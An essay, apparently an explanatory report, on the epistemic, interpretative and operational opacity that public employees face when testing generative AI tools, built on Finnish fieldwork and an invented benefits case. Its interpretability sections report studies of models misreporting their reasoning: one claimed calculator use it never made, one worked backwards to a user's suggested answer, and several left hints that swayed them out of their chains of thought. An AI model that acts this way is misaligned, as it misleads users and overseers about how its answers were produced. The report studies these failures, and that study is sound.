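# Epistemic, interpretative and operational opacity when public employees test AI tools

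## Public employees as testers of AI tools

Generative AI tools are programs that draft, summarise or answer questions at a user's request. Public administrations in many countries are now testing them. Ordinary employees do much of this testing, using a tool on their own cases while the organisation decides whether to adopt it. Few of these testers are engineers, and they have their usual work to finish as well.

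The sociologist Marta Choroszewicz (2026) studied public employees who test AI tools in Finland. Her paper, *Positioning public sector practitioners as 'moral crumple zones'*, reports that they do not know what information the system has, do not understand why it gave an answer, and cannot make it work reliably. She calls these problems epistemic, interpretative and operational opacity.

The benefits promised for AI tools make administrations' interest easy to understand. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), an American think tank, describes how promoters have offered AI to state and local governments with limited funding as a way to raise productivity and improve service. In Europe, *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) lists much the same promises, along with relief from bureaucratic routine. Testers are supposed to help find out whether a given tool delivers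 these benefits in a given office.

### What the tools do

Every tool of this kind contains a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the model on huge amounts of text until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. Aalto University's *Five things everyone should know about AI in the workplace* calls generative AI a predictor rather than a genius. The model produces an answer by predicting one word or fragment, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until the answer is complete.

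The model generates text without looking anything up. If it states the correct income limit for a benefit, that is because its training made the correct figure a likely continuation of the sentence. The model does not reflect rule changes made after its training ended. The tone of official guidance is easy to predict because thousands of documents share it, so a wrong figure appears in a sentence as well formed as a right one. *Administrative decision-making with generative AI* (2026), an article in *Administration and Society*, describes the tendency of these models to produce "plausible but inaccurate outputs".

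The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The agency collects its guidance documents, and software divides them into passages and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, a search component selects the passages that seem to match it best. The tool sends those passages to the model with the question, and the model composes its answer from both. This lets the tool use a circular issued last week without anyone retraining the model.

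Retrieval adds a source of information, but it can also introduce errors. Someone has to replace the old circular with the new one in the collection, the search has to find the right passage, and the model has to follow it. *Administrative decision-making with generative AI* recommends that agencies combine retrieval with fixed procedures for verifying what the model writes. Verification matters as much as retrieval because a model can misreport a passage that the search found correctly.

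### How a trial differs from a developer's evaluation

A trial is a limited period in which an organisation evaluates a tool by using it. The developer has normally evaluated the model by then, so it may be unclear what a caseworker could add.

Testing by public employees has little in common with a typical evaluation before release. In such an evaluation, the developer puts a prepared set of questions to the model and compares the outputs with answers that the evaluators already hold. A wrong answer lowers the model's score but harms nobody. The evaluators can repeat a question many times, change one setting while keeping the others fixed, and inspect records of what the system did during the test.

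A public employee who tests an AI tool asks it questions from her own cases. Often she asks because she does not know the answer, so she cannot check the output without doing the research she hoped the tool would spare her. She asks once or twice and moves on because she has other cases to handle. She sees the output but usually little or nothing of the search or settings behind it. Output she accepts may end up in a letter or a decision about somebody's income.

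The developer cannot do the tester's job. A good score on general questions gives little information about how well a tool handles one agency's guidance, with its abbreviations and nested exceptions. Because employees know these details, the agency has a sound reason to try the tool in real work, even though performance is hard to measure there.

### How common testing and unofficial use are

Surveys of public employees measure different things, and none of the figures below separates out people in a formal trial. They do show that it is no longer unusual for public employees to test AI tools.

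The City of Tampere's *Humane digital transformation* describes the use of AI in one region of Finland, the country where Choroszewicz did her fieldwork. Around 2,800 people in Tampere and its neighbouring municipalities use a secure Copilot chat service, and around 900 municipal employees use the more advanced Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. More than 150 employees joined a learning circle in spring 2025 to practise building their own AI assistants. The city finds the assistant most useful where staff need guidance and have a lot of material to get through. An outdated passage can also do harm in this kind of work.

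Tampere University's *AI transforms work in Finland* reports that AI adoption was relatively slow across Finnish working life as a whole and that use remained concentrated among highly educated employees. Researchers followed 2,109 workers in all sectors over three survey waves and conducted 54 interviews in six organisations.

Earlier surveys from Britain and the United States give rough levels of generative AI use in the public sector. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024) reports that 45% of 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services were aware of generative AI use. Awareness is a loose measure of use, since many people may know about the same colleague's use. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, found that one in four American state and local government employees reported using generative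 AI for work tasks, and one in six reported doing so at least weekly. The institute compared this with the two-thirds of private-sector workers who reported use as of early 2024. Both public-sector figures have probably risen since.

Some of this use has no official standing. *GenAI in the shadows*, by Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, reports a survey of public sector managers in seven EU countries, carried out for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Most managers said that their organisations already used AI of some kind. A "substantial minority" used generative AI tools in their own work or planned to, often for help with writing. Much of this was "shadow" adoption, in which employees start using a tool on their own initiative and no organisational policy covers it. The survey's summary gives no percentages, and the respondents were managers, whose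 habits may differ from those of the people who handle claims.

Several people interviewed for UNSW BusinessThink's *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service* knew of colleagues who used unauthorised programs to get more done, often on personal devices to get round restrictions on office systems. This testimony is second-hand and can't be used to estimate how many people do this, but it suggests that a ban can lead employees to hide their use of these tools rather than stop.

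Unofficial users learn by trial and error, as official testers do, but their organisation does not collect what they find. If one of them discovers that a tool gives outdated answers about a benefit, her colleagues may never hear about it. A formal trial at least gives testers a place to report such problems.

Administrations and employees have different views of what holds employees back. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on generative AI in European public administrations lists governance, data protection, readiness, and technological sovereignty (roughly, the wish not to depend on foreign suppliers) as organisational challenges. In the Australian interviews, restrictions on office systems stood out as a barrier, and interviewees also worried that public servants might not be getting guidance on how to use the tools carefully and safely.

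*Administration med algoritmer* (Hermansen, Bergmann and Rasmussen, 2026) is the most direct attempt to map barriers from the employees' side. It analyses questionnaire answers from 620 members of HK Stat, a trade union for administrative staff in the Danish state. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents by the pattern of their answers, it identifies profiles of employees who perceive similar barriers to using large language models. It then examines what each profile implies for autonomy at work and for the skills employees feel they need. If obstacles differ by profile, a single training course for the whole office will suit some testers better than others. The respondents all belong to one union, so they may not represent the wider workforce, and the barriers they perceive do not show how well they use the tools.

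### The Finnish fieldwork

Surveys of this sort show who uses a tool and how often, but reveal little about what happens when a caseworker gets a strange answer from one. *Enacting AI in everyday work*, a study of early implementation in a public sector organisation, notes that research has focused on outcomes, success factors and leaders' views, and comparatively little on employees. Choroszewicz makes a similar complaint, and her article is an attempt to fill the gap.

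The article appeared in 2026 in *Government Information Quarterly*, a peer-reviewed journal. It draws on 2.5 years of ethnographic fieldwork on AI innovation in two Finnish organisations. Ethnographers spend long periods with the people they study, watching them work and talking with them about it. Choroszewicz selected three cases of work support tools from this fieldwork and examined their use in both administrative and frontline work. She counts Microsoft 365 Copilot and other AI assistants as work support tools.

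The article belongs to a larger project. On her university profile, Choroszewicz describes data from two public administration organisations, including more than 100 interviews and more than 400 hours of observation. These data also cover decision support tools and predictive algorithms, so the totals are for the whole project rather than the sample behind the article's three cases.

Her main argument is that testers become "moral crumple zones", a term the researcher Madeleine Elish coined for people who are blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. She identifies five mechanisms that put testers in this position. The article's highlights list the three kinds of opacity and the finding that testers' control and accountability do not match.

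Fieldwork of this length is good evidence that a difficulty exists and of how it arises, because an observer who stays for years sees failed attempts and private workarounds that a questionnaire would miss. But two organisations in one country cannot show how common the difficulty is. Finland may also be a special case. The title of Choroszewicz's current project refers to the "technology-enthusiastic context" of Finnish public administration, and testers in a more sceptical setting might be under less pressure to make a tool succeed. The fieldwork lasted 2.5 years and led to a publication in 2026, so it must have begun by early 2024 or so, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Some errors that her testers met have probably disappeared, but the position of the tester, who has to judge a system from its outputs alone, has changed much less.

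### A claims specialist and a rule that changed

An invented example helps distinguish the three kinds of opacity. A claims specialist at a benefits agency is testing an AI assistant that retrieves passages from the agency's guidance. On the first of last month, the limit on backdating housing allowance fell from three months before the application date to one. An applicant who moved into her flat four months ago has just applied, and the specialist asks the assistant how far back the agency can pay.

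The assistant replies that the agency can pay for up to three months before the application if the applicant lived in the flat during that time. The answer is wrong, although it is fluent and sounds like the guidance. If the specialist relies on it, the agency overpays by two months, and the applicant may later have to return money she has already spent on rent.

The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* describes a Finnish tool for claims specialists who had to find their way through "complex, scattered and ever-changing guidance documents". The project continued even though the tool did not perform as promised.

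Several faults could have produced the wrong answer the specialist received, and they would all look the same to her. Perhaps nobody had added the new guidance to the collection, or the search returned the old passage because its wording was closer to her question, or the model received both passages and used the wrong one.

### Working definitions

Choroszewicz names the three kinds of opacity in her highlights but does not define them there. The working definitions that follow give each label a precise sense and fit the situation she describes.

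- **Epistemic opacity:** the tester cannot tell what information the system has, how current it is or what is missing.
- **Interpretative opacity:** the tester cannot tell why the system gave this output and not another.
- **Operational opacity:** the tester cannot predict how her own actions affect the system, and so cannot operate or control it reliably in her work.

The claims specialist faces epistemic opacity when she cannot tell whether the collection includes the new one-month limit. She faces interpretative opacity when she cannot tell why the assistant answered "three months", and operational opacity when she rewords her question or adds the date without knowing whether this will help.

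The three-part list comes from a single article by Choroszewicz and is not an established classification, but the general idea of opacity behind it has wider support. All three definitions describe a relation between a person and a system in which the person lacks some knowledge, understanding or control that her task requires. Facchini and Termine, who write on the philosophy of explainable AI, also hold that opacity depends on the context of use and on users' purposes and characteristics. They object to the habit of calling a system opaque simply because it is less transparent than a traditional one, such as a set of explicit rules. In a benefits office, for example, a rule-based calculator is transparent to the programmer who wrote the rules but may be thoroughly opaque to a caseworker who has never seen them.

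The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys had already used "epistemic opacity" in a different sense, for a feature of computational processes. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) characterises it as the inability of the person responsible for a decision to survey, in good time, the steps that lead from a known input to a known desirable output. The working definition above concerns the information that the system holds instead. With a complete list of the documents in the collection, each with its date, the claims specialist could tell whether the one-month limit was there, but the steps of the model's computation would be as hard to survey as before.

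## Epistemic opacity, or not knowing what the system knows

The claims specialist who asked about backdated housing allowance needed one fact, the new one-month limit. To judge the answer, she would want to know whether the assistant had that fact, which document it came from and how recent the document was. Epistemic opacity means that she cannot determine these things for her question.

It matters whether the wrong answer arose because a circular was missing from the collection or because the search failed to find it, since the remedy is to update the collection in the first case and improve the search in the second.

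An employee's job also affects what she can find out about the tool. She could phone the unit that maintains the tool's document collection and perhaps have an answer in two days, but the applicant is waiting now. An agency can therefore reduce epistemic opacity without changing the tool, for instance by giving her a list of the documents.

A tester can be in this position without feeling uncertain. If she confidently but wrongly believes that the assistant covers last month's guidance, she knows no more about what it covers than a colleague who is unsure, and she is more likely to send the letter.

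### Where a tool's information can sit

The model's weights, its adjustable values, reflect only text from before a cut-off date. The tester can see at most the date the vendor states, and only if the interface shows which model she is using. Even a correct date doesn't guarantee that the model reflects the rules in force on that date. People write about a rule for years, so the old version may appear on thousands of pages by the cut-off and a recent change on only a handful. Guidance that exists only on an agency's intranet may never have been in the training text.

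The document index fills some of these gaps but has more mundane problems of its own. An old circular may remain in the collection next to the new one. The software may not have processed this week's uploads yet, or may have failed to read a scanned page. The search usually passes on only a few passages, say five, and the right one may rank sixth. The software also splits documents at awkward points, so one passage may contain the three-month rule and the next the sentence that restricts it to older applications. At best, the tester sees the titles of the documents the tool cites. She doesn't see the passages that ranked lower, and the citations can't show her that a document was never uploaded.

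Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot normally search only the indexed files that the user has permission to open. This protects confidential material, but two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers. If a user can't open the relevant folder, the assistant may answer from the remaining files, and the user gets no message that any were excluded.

A tester may not know what text the model receives, even in the conversation, which seems the most transparent part of the system because she typed much of it herself. A model can process only so much text at once. When a conversation or an attachment exceeds that limit, the software may cut it off, drop the earliest messages or replace them with a summary. The tester still sees everything on her screen and naturally assumes that the model receives it too. The model usually also receives standing instructions from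 the vendor or the agency, which she can't see.

Web search can supply newer information than the model's weights if the agency has switched it on and the tool runs a search for the tester's question. The tester can open the links, but a search may still miss an official page that blocks automated access, or return a page about another year's rules or another country's benefit.

The output looks much the same whichever of these places it draws on. The University of Eastern Finland reports that in the Finnish guidance project, where claims specialists had to work with scattered documents, the tool's technical opacity and the allure of generative AI made it hard to pinpoint why the tool failed. If the project team had trouble finding the cause, a tester who sees only the answer is unlikely to find it.

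### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant had answered "one month" while the collection still contained only the old circular, perhaps because the model picked up the limit for a different benefit, which is also one month. The applicant gets the right amount, and a colleague who only counts correct answers would record a success, but the specialist still can't tell whether the answer was informed or lucky. Her epistemic opacity is unchanged, and the definition rightly includes this case because the same process will go wrong on the next rule.

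A model can also fail to produce a fact that it is able to produce. For example, if the limit changed two years ago, well before the training cut-off, the model might give the old limit when the specialist asks how far back the agency can pay, but the new one when she asks what the reform changed. Some information about the change was therefore in the weights even when the model gave the old limit. Even ten wrong answers can't prove that the information is absent, because another wording might retrieve it. Epistemic opacity is the specialist's uncertainty about whether the model has the information at all, which is separate from the operational problem of finding a wording that retrieves it.

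The most awkward case is output stating that the tool has read a document it never received. The specialist attaches a long piece of guidance, the upload fails, and the model gets only the file name. It may still produce "I have read the attached guidance" and a plausible summary, because replies to such requests usually begin that way and the file name reveals the subject. The specialist now wrongly believes the system has the document. She can test this by asking for a detail that appears only deep in the document, such as a footnote on page 40, and comparing the answer with the page. A question about the opening pages would not reveal whether the software had cut the attachment off halfway.

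### Why the tool's own report is weak evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives the employee little reason to rely on the assistant's answer when she asks how sure it is.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models produce confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. The argument is theoretical and begins with the model's initial training on text. A model can learn to avoid an error if true and false statements follow different patterns, as correct and incorrect spellings do. Where it cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will produce some false ones. For example, no pattern shows whether "the agency can pay for three months" or "the agency can pay for one month" is true.

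Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, which is better than the zero for "I don't know" even when *p* is 0.05. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, the expected score of a guess would be *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.75. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, and they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help.

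Training on human ratings also encourages models to answer confidently. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Researchers disagree about how much better incentives could achieve. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof does not establish how often a model errs on questions about housing allowance, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The same review also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

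Testers get free text, however, so the only confidence they see is what the model puts into words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this stated confidence in 15 leading models. It prompted each model to state how likely its answer was to be right and graded the statements with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An overconfident model that is right 70% of the time but always states 95% would average about 0.27, which is worse than if it always stated 70% (0.21) or even 50% (0.25).

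Several of the 15 models had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a baseline for calibrated random answering. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. An agency that picks a tool for its accuracy therefore can't assume that the tool's expressions of doubt are reliable.

Small models, which an agency might run on its own computers, can be even worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion weights that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right. It also describes evidence that the spread of probabilities a model assigns to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated confidence does. Developers could use these probabilities, but the tester usually sees only the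 written answer.

A more recent model does somewhat better at ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then assigned each a probability of success and attempted them. It was highly overconfident, but the problems it solved had more often than not received higher probabilities than the ones it failed to solve, so the ranking carried some information. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates will tend to select those it has overestimated. The results also may not apply to benefit rules, which are very different from research mathematics.

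None of these experiments asked a model whether it had received a particular document, so they are only indirect evidence about the failed upload. But a model's statements about which documents it can access come from the same process of prediction, and nothing suggests that they are more reliable. A message from the search software, such as "no matching documents", is better evidence because it records what the software did.

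### What disclosure could reveal

Other people know much of what the specialist can't see. The vendor knows the training cut-off and which data it bought or collected. The agency's administrators can find out which documents are in the index, when the software last processed them and which folders each group of users may open. Vendor secrecy, poor documentation and weak contracts keep this information from testers, and disclosing it would remove that part of the problem.

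Choroszewicz lists the limited transparency of AI tools' development as one of the five mechanisms that turn testers into moral crumple zones. In *AI in the public sector*, Imogen Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, finds the same problem higher up the organisation. She writes that procurement procedures, commercial confidentiality and jargon from both suppliers and public services make it hard even for insiders to learn how a tool uses data.

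Nobody, however, can list what a model's weights contain. They are billions of numbers, and no single one stands for the rule on backdating. Even if a vendor published every document in its training data, the specialist would not learn what the model retained, or whether a question about backdating would bring it out. She can find out only by testing, and as the case of the two wordings showed, a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the information.

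### Risk flags from undefined categories

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Critical analytics?* (2024) describes in unusual detail what happens when frontline workers do not know what an output is based on. From May to September 2020, the institute's researchers studied the London Borough of Barking and Dagenham, which had begun using OneView, a system from the private company Xantura. OneView combined the council's records on social care, housing, benefits and education. For children's social workers, it produced case summaries and alerts that predicted, for example, that a child would soon need a higher level of protection. Users of this predictive system were in much the same position as users of generative AI tools.

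The summaries flagged risks under headings such as "risky / undesirable behaviour". Almost none of the staff the researchers interviewed knew how the system defined its risk factors or where to look up the definitions. The researchers asked for definitions of several, including "general concerns", but did not receive them. Even some of the staff introducing the system were unsure which fields of the council's records went into the risk model.

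One interviewee hesitated to use the information about debt in the summaries because its origin was unclear. The interviewee also couldn't tell whether an "average" level of debt referred to the households in OneView, the ward or the whole borough. This is an almost pure case of epistemic opacity. The figure might have been correct, but a social worker couldn't put it in a report to a family without knowing what it described.

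Interviewees also complained that OneView had no data from the police or health services. This was a serious limitation but not opacity, because they knew about the gap and could allow for it. They could not do that with a category nobody had defined for them. Most of the frontline staff interviewed in children's social care did not value or accept the summaries and alerts, and one told the researchers "we can't rely on it".

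The same council used a separate version of OneView to decide which residents to contact first during the pandemic. It counted each person's risk factors, such as age or a medical condition, and listed the people with the most first. Staff understood the method, could explain it to residents and found the tool useful. The Ada Lovelace Institute attributes this to the tool's transparency and clear purpose. The comparison doesn't show how much each mattered, because deciding whom to phone first is also far easier than predicting harm to a child, and residents hardly needed to be told why the council was calling.

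The study covers one council in the first months of a project. In the foreword, the council's chief executive writes that the council has since procured the platform again and changed much of its approach. Generative AI tools may also affect their users differently. OneView's summaries showed the undefined categories by name, so social workers could ask what they meant. A language model might include the same category in a fluent paragraph, where fewer social workers would notice it.

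### Remedies

Disclosure by model developers is the most systematically measured aspect of this opacity. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. In October 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported this edition as the current one (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

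The fall is hard to interpret because fifty-five of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, but the averages don't show how much of the drop this explains.

In 2025, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, mainly training data and computing power. The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. IBM earned all 34, so such disclosure appears possible. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons other companies withhold this information. Microsoft declined to take part, so a public employee who tests Copilot will find no score for its maker.

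An agency can use such results when it chooses a supplier. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's website for the project, reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many of these points as the rest. But as Exame notes, the index measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. The claims specialist could not learn from IBM's 34 points which backdating limit its model is likely to give her.

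The EU's AI Act now requires some of this disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the main sources and kinds of data they used for training, following a template from the European Commission. The summary can help a copyright holder, or an agency that wants to know whether a model has seen much Finnish text, but it is far too coarse to show whether a particular circular was included. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for these models scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. They scored the companies in 2025, too early to judge the law's effect.

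Public registers of algorithms describe tools that administrations use. Britain created a standard for such records in 2021, and its previous government announced that all central departments would have to follow it. Only nine records were complete when Parker wrote, though the number has probably grown since. A good entry can tell a tester what a tool is for, who supplies it and what kinds of data it uses. It can also save one agency from repeating another's failed pilot; Parker has sat in many meetings where officials learned of each other's projects by chance. But an entry describes a tool at one time, and the specialist's problem arose from a rule that had changed the month before.

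Source citations come closer to what she needs. If the assistant links its answer to a circular and shows the date, she can open it and notice that it predates the change. This works only if the software links to a passage it retrieved, because a model that writes its own references can invent them. A citation also doesn't establish that the model based its answer on the cited passage. And if the old circular has no end date, the link will make a wrong answer look well supported.

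An internal review at Barking and Dagenham from December 2019, which the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes, found that staff were more confident in OneView "when there is transparency on the data sources and date of refresh". Their confidence doesn't show that the system was accurate, but a dated list of documents lets a tester check whether the collection includes a rule issued last month. When a tool uses an index of an agency's own guidance, the agency can give testers such a list without asking the vendor for anything secret.

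The list won't show how the tool handled a particular question. To show that, the tool has to display the passages it passed to the model and warn the user when it cuts off an attachment or cannot open a folder. Only the vendor can build these functions, so the agency has to ask for them before it signs the contract. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends standard contract clauses that would give councils access to a system's underlying model and training data. For testers of a generative AI tool, a right to see the retrieved passages would probably be more useful.

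## Interpretative opacity, or not understanding why it gave an answer

Suppose the vendor has built a display that shows the retrieved passages. The claims specialist asks again how far back the agency can pay housing allowance, and this time she sees that the software sent the model both circulars, the old one with the three-month limit and the new one with the one-month limit, each with its date. The assistant still answers "three months". She now knows which documents the model received but still can't tell why it produced that answer.

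Interpretative opacity remains when the tester cannot tell which parts of the input, or which patterns learned in training, made the system give one output rather than another. The specialist wants to know why it answered "three months" when the newer circular gave one month. It is true that the model predicted those words, but that doesn't help her. Perhaps the old passage came first, or its wording was closer to hers. Years of web pages about the old rule may have outweighed a single circular, or she may have mentioned three months in her question.

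Each cause would lead to errors in different cases. If her wording caused the error, a neutral question would help. If the training text outweighed the circular, the tool could get any recently changed rule wrong.

### Why the computation does not read as reasons

When officials explain a decision, they name a rule and the facts that make it apply. The computation that turns the specialist's question into an answer contains no such rule or facts. The model multiplies and adds long lists of numbers through many layers, and repeats this for every word or word fragment of the answer. An engineer with access to the model could record every step, but the record would do little to explain the answer, just as a log of every voltage in a payroll computer would do little to explain a mistake in a payslip.

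The network's parts don't have clear meanings either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, the American company Anthropic. They write that neurons, the network's basic units, typically perform many functions that seem unrelated. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a concept such as backdating is unlikely to have a neuron to itself.

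Addition is a useful test case because people can easily explain how they do it: they add the ones, carry, and add the tens. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reverse-engineered three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, a kind of spiral. A helix can store a number's size as height along the axis and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the last digit, as an angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

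Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude computed 36 + 59. One path through the network used the approximate sizes of the two numbers to estimate a sum near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to produce a final 5. Together they gave 95. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic references, where it helped predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. An official has no word for such a component and would not think of it as a reason for an answer.

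### The model's own account

A tester can ask the tool why it gave an answer. Choroszewicz notes that the tools are marketed as "sparring buddies". This encourages testers to ask, since a sparring partner should be able to explain a remark.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the computation behind the 95 in that same conversation and again found the rough estimate and the last-digit lookup, not the schoolbook method. They attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain and to add separately, with nothing in training that makes the two agree. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learns to add as training adjusts its weights until the sums come out right.

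The reply about carrying the 1 is a plausible explanation, because a competent person might well give it and it leads to the right sum. But it isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe what produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A faithful account of the helix, for example, would strike most readers as bizarre.

One sum in one model proves that an explanation can be false when the answer is correct, so a tester can't infer from a correct answer that the explanation is true. This one example doesn't establish how often such explanations are false.

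If the specialist asks why the limit is three months, the assistant might reply that the new limit applies only to tenancies that began after the change. Real transitional rules often work this way. The reply is somewhat useful because it gives her a clause to look for in the circular, and if the clause isn't there, she has caught an error. But she can't tell from the reply whether the model's computation had anything to do with tenancies.

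### Displayed reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. There is more reason to think these steps are faithful than to think an explanation written afterwards is. The model generates the answer from all the text so far, including the steps, so the steps can influence the answer, although this doesn't show that they did.

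Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the researchers confirmed by tracing that it computed the square root of 64 on the way. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, though their method could have missed one. In the third, the user included an answer they said they had worked out by hand, and Claude worked backwards from it to an intermediate value that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written steps changed to reach the new one.

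Tracing takes too much work to measure how often this happens, so researchers plant hints instead. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention the hint.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) used six types of hint to test whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in those tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a tester shouldn't take length as a sign of thoroughness.

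Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions from two standard tests, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One type of hint only reordered the options. The other five added text, and in 10,276 cases the model switched to the option that the text suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended very little on the size of the model and a good deal on the type of hint.

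| What the added text suggested | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

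The first two hints in the table are the ones a public employee is most likely to give by accident. She may continue a conversation in which the assistant has already answered "three months", or mention that her supervisor thinks the answer is three months. An employee at a benefits agency is unlikely to paste in a stolen answer key.

The percentages depend heavily on who judges. Young used a second method, which searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It found acknowledgment in 82.6% of cases overall and in 97.3% of cases with the professor hint, where Sonnet had found 53.9%. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Young had asked Sonnet whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a chain of thought mentions the professor, appears to work through the question independently and then arrives at the professor's answer, the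 keyword search would count it as acknowledgment but Sonnet might not.

DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge's criterion was broader and that the model may have changed. An agency therefore can't use these figures to predict how often its own assistant will fail to mention something that influenced an answer. The newer models from DeepSeek and from Qwen, another Chinese family, did better than their predecessors, which is encouraging, though it rests on two comparisons.

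Most employees read only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may be brevity, because the answer to a multiple-choice question leaves little room for explanation. Either way, an office tool that hides the chain of thought, or shows only a summary of it, may remove the only place where the hint's influence was visible.

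Even the full chain of reasoning may include steps that did not help produce the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes experiments that probed models' internal activity and found that some models had reached an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that it can mention a hint that had no influence on the reasoning. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to consider option B first, and the argument it then writes for B produces the answer. The chain omits what prompted the argument, but it includes the argument that led to the answer. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, though the logical point doesn't depend on their size.

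*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to separate such cases. Its method restarts the model many times from different points in its reasoning and compares the final answers. This can show whether a hint led to one badly illogical step or slightly biased many steps. The specialist might spot an illogical step by reading the reasoning, but when a slight bias is spread over twenty sentences, each one can seem reasonable to her.

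### Citations

A citation may not show where a sentence came from, even though it appears to. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the sentence. It is faithful only if the document also causally influenced the sentence. A model asked for the capital of Germany might produce "Berlin" from its weights, then cite a retrieved document because it contains the same fact. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls the process post-rationalisation.

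They tested for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. After the model answered a question with citations, the researchers copied a few words from the answer into a document that it had not cited for those words, and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document, they took this as a sign that it had been matching words. This happened in 12% of cases when they altered a randomly chosen document, 57% when they altered a relevant document that the model had not cited, and 55% when they altered one that it had cited for something else.

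These figures lack a baseline, because the model might have cited some of the altered documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with one and subtracted it:

attributable rate = P(citation, given planted words) − P(citation, given no planted words)

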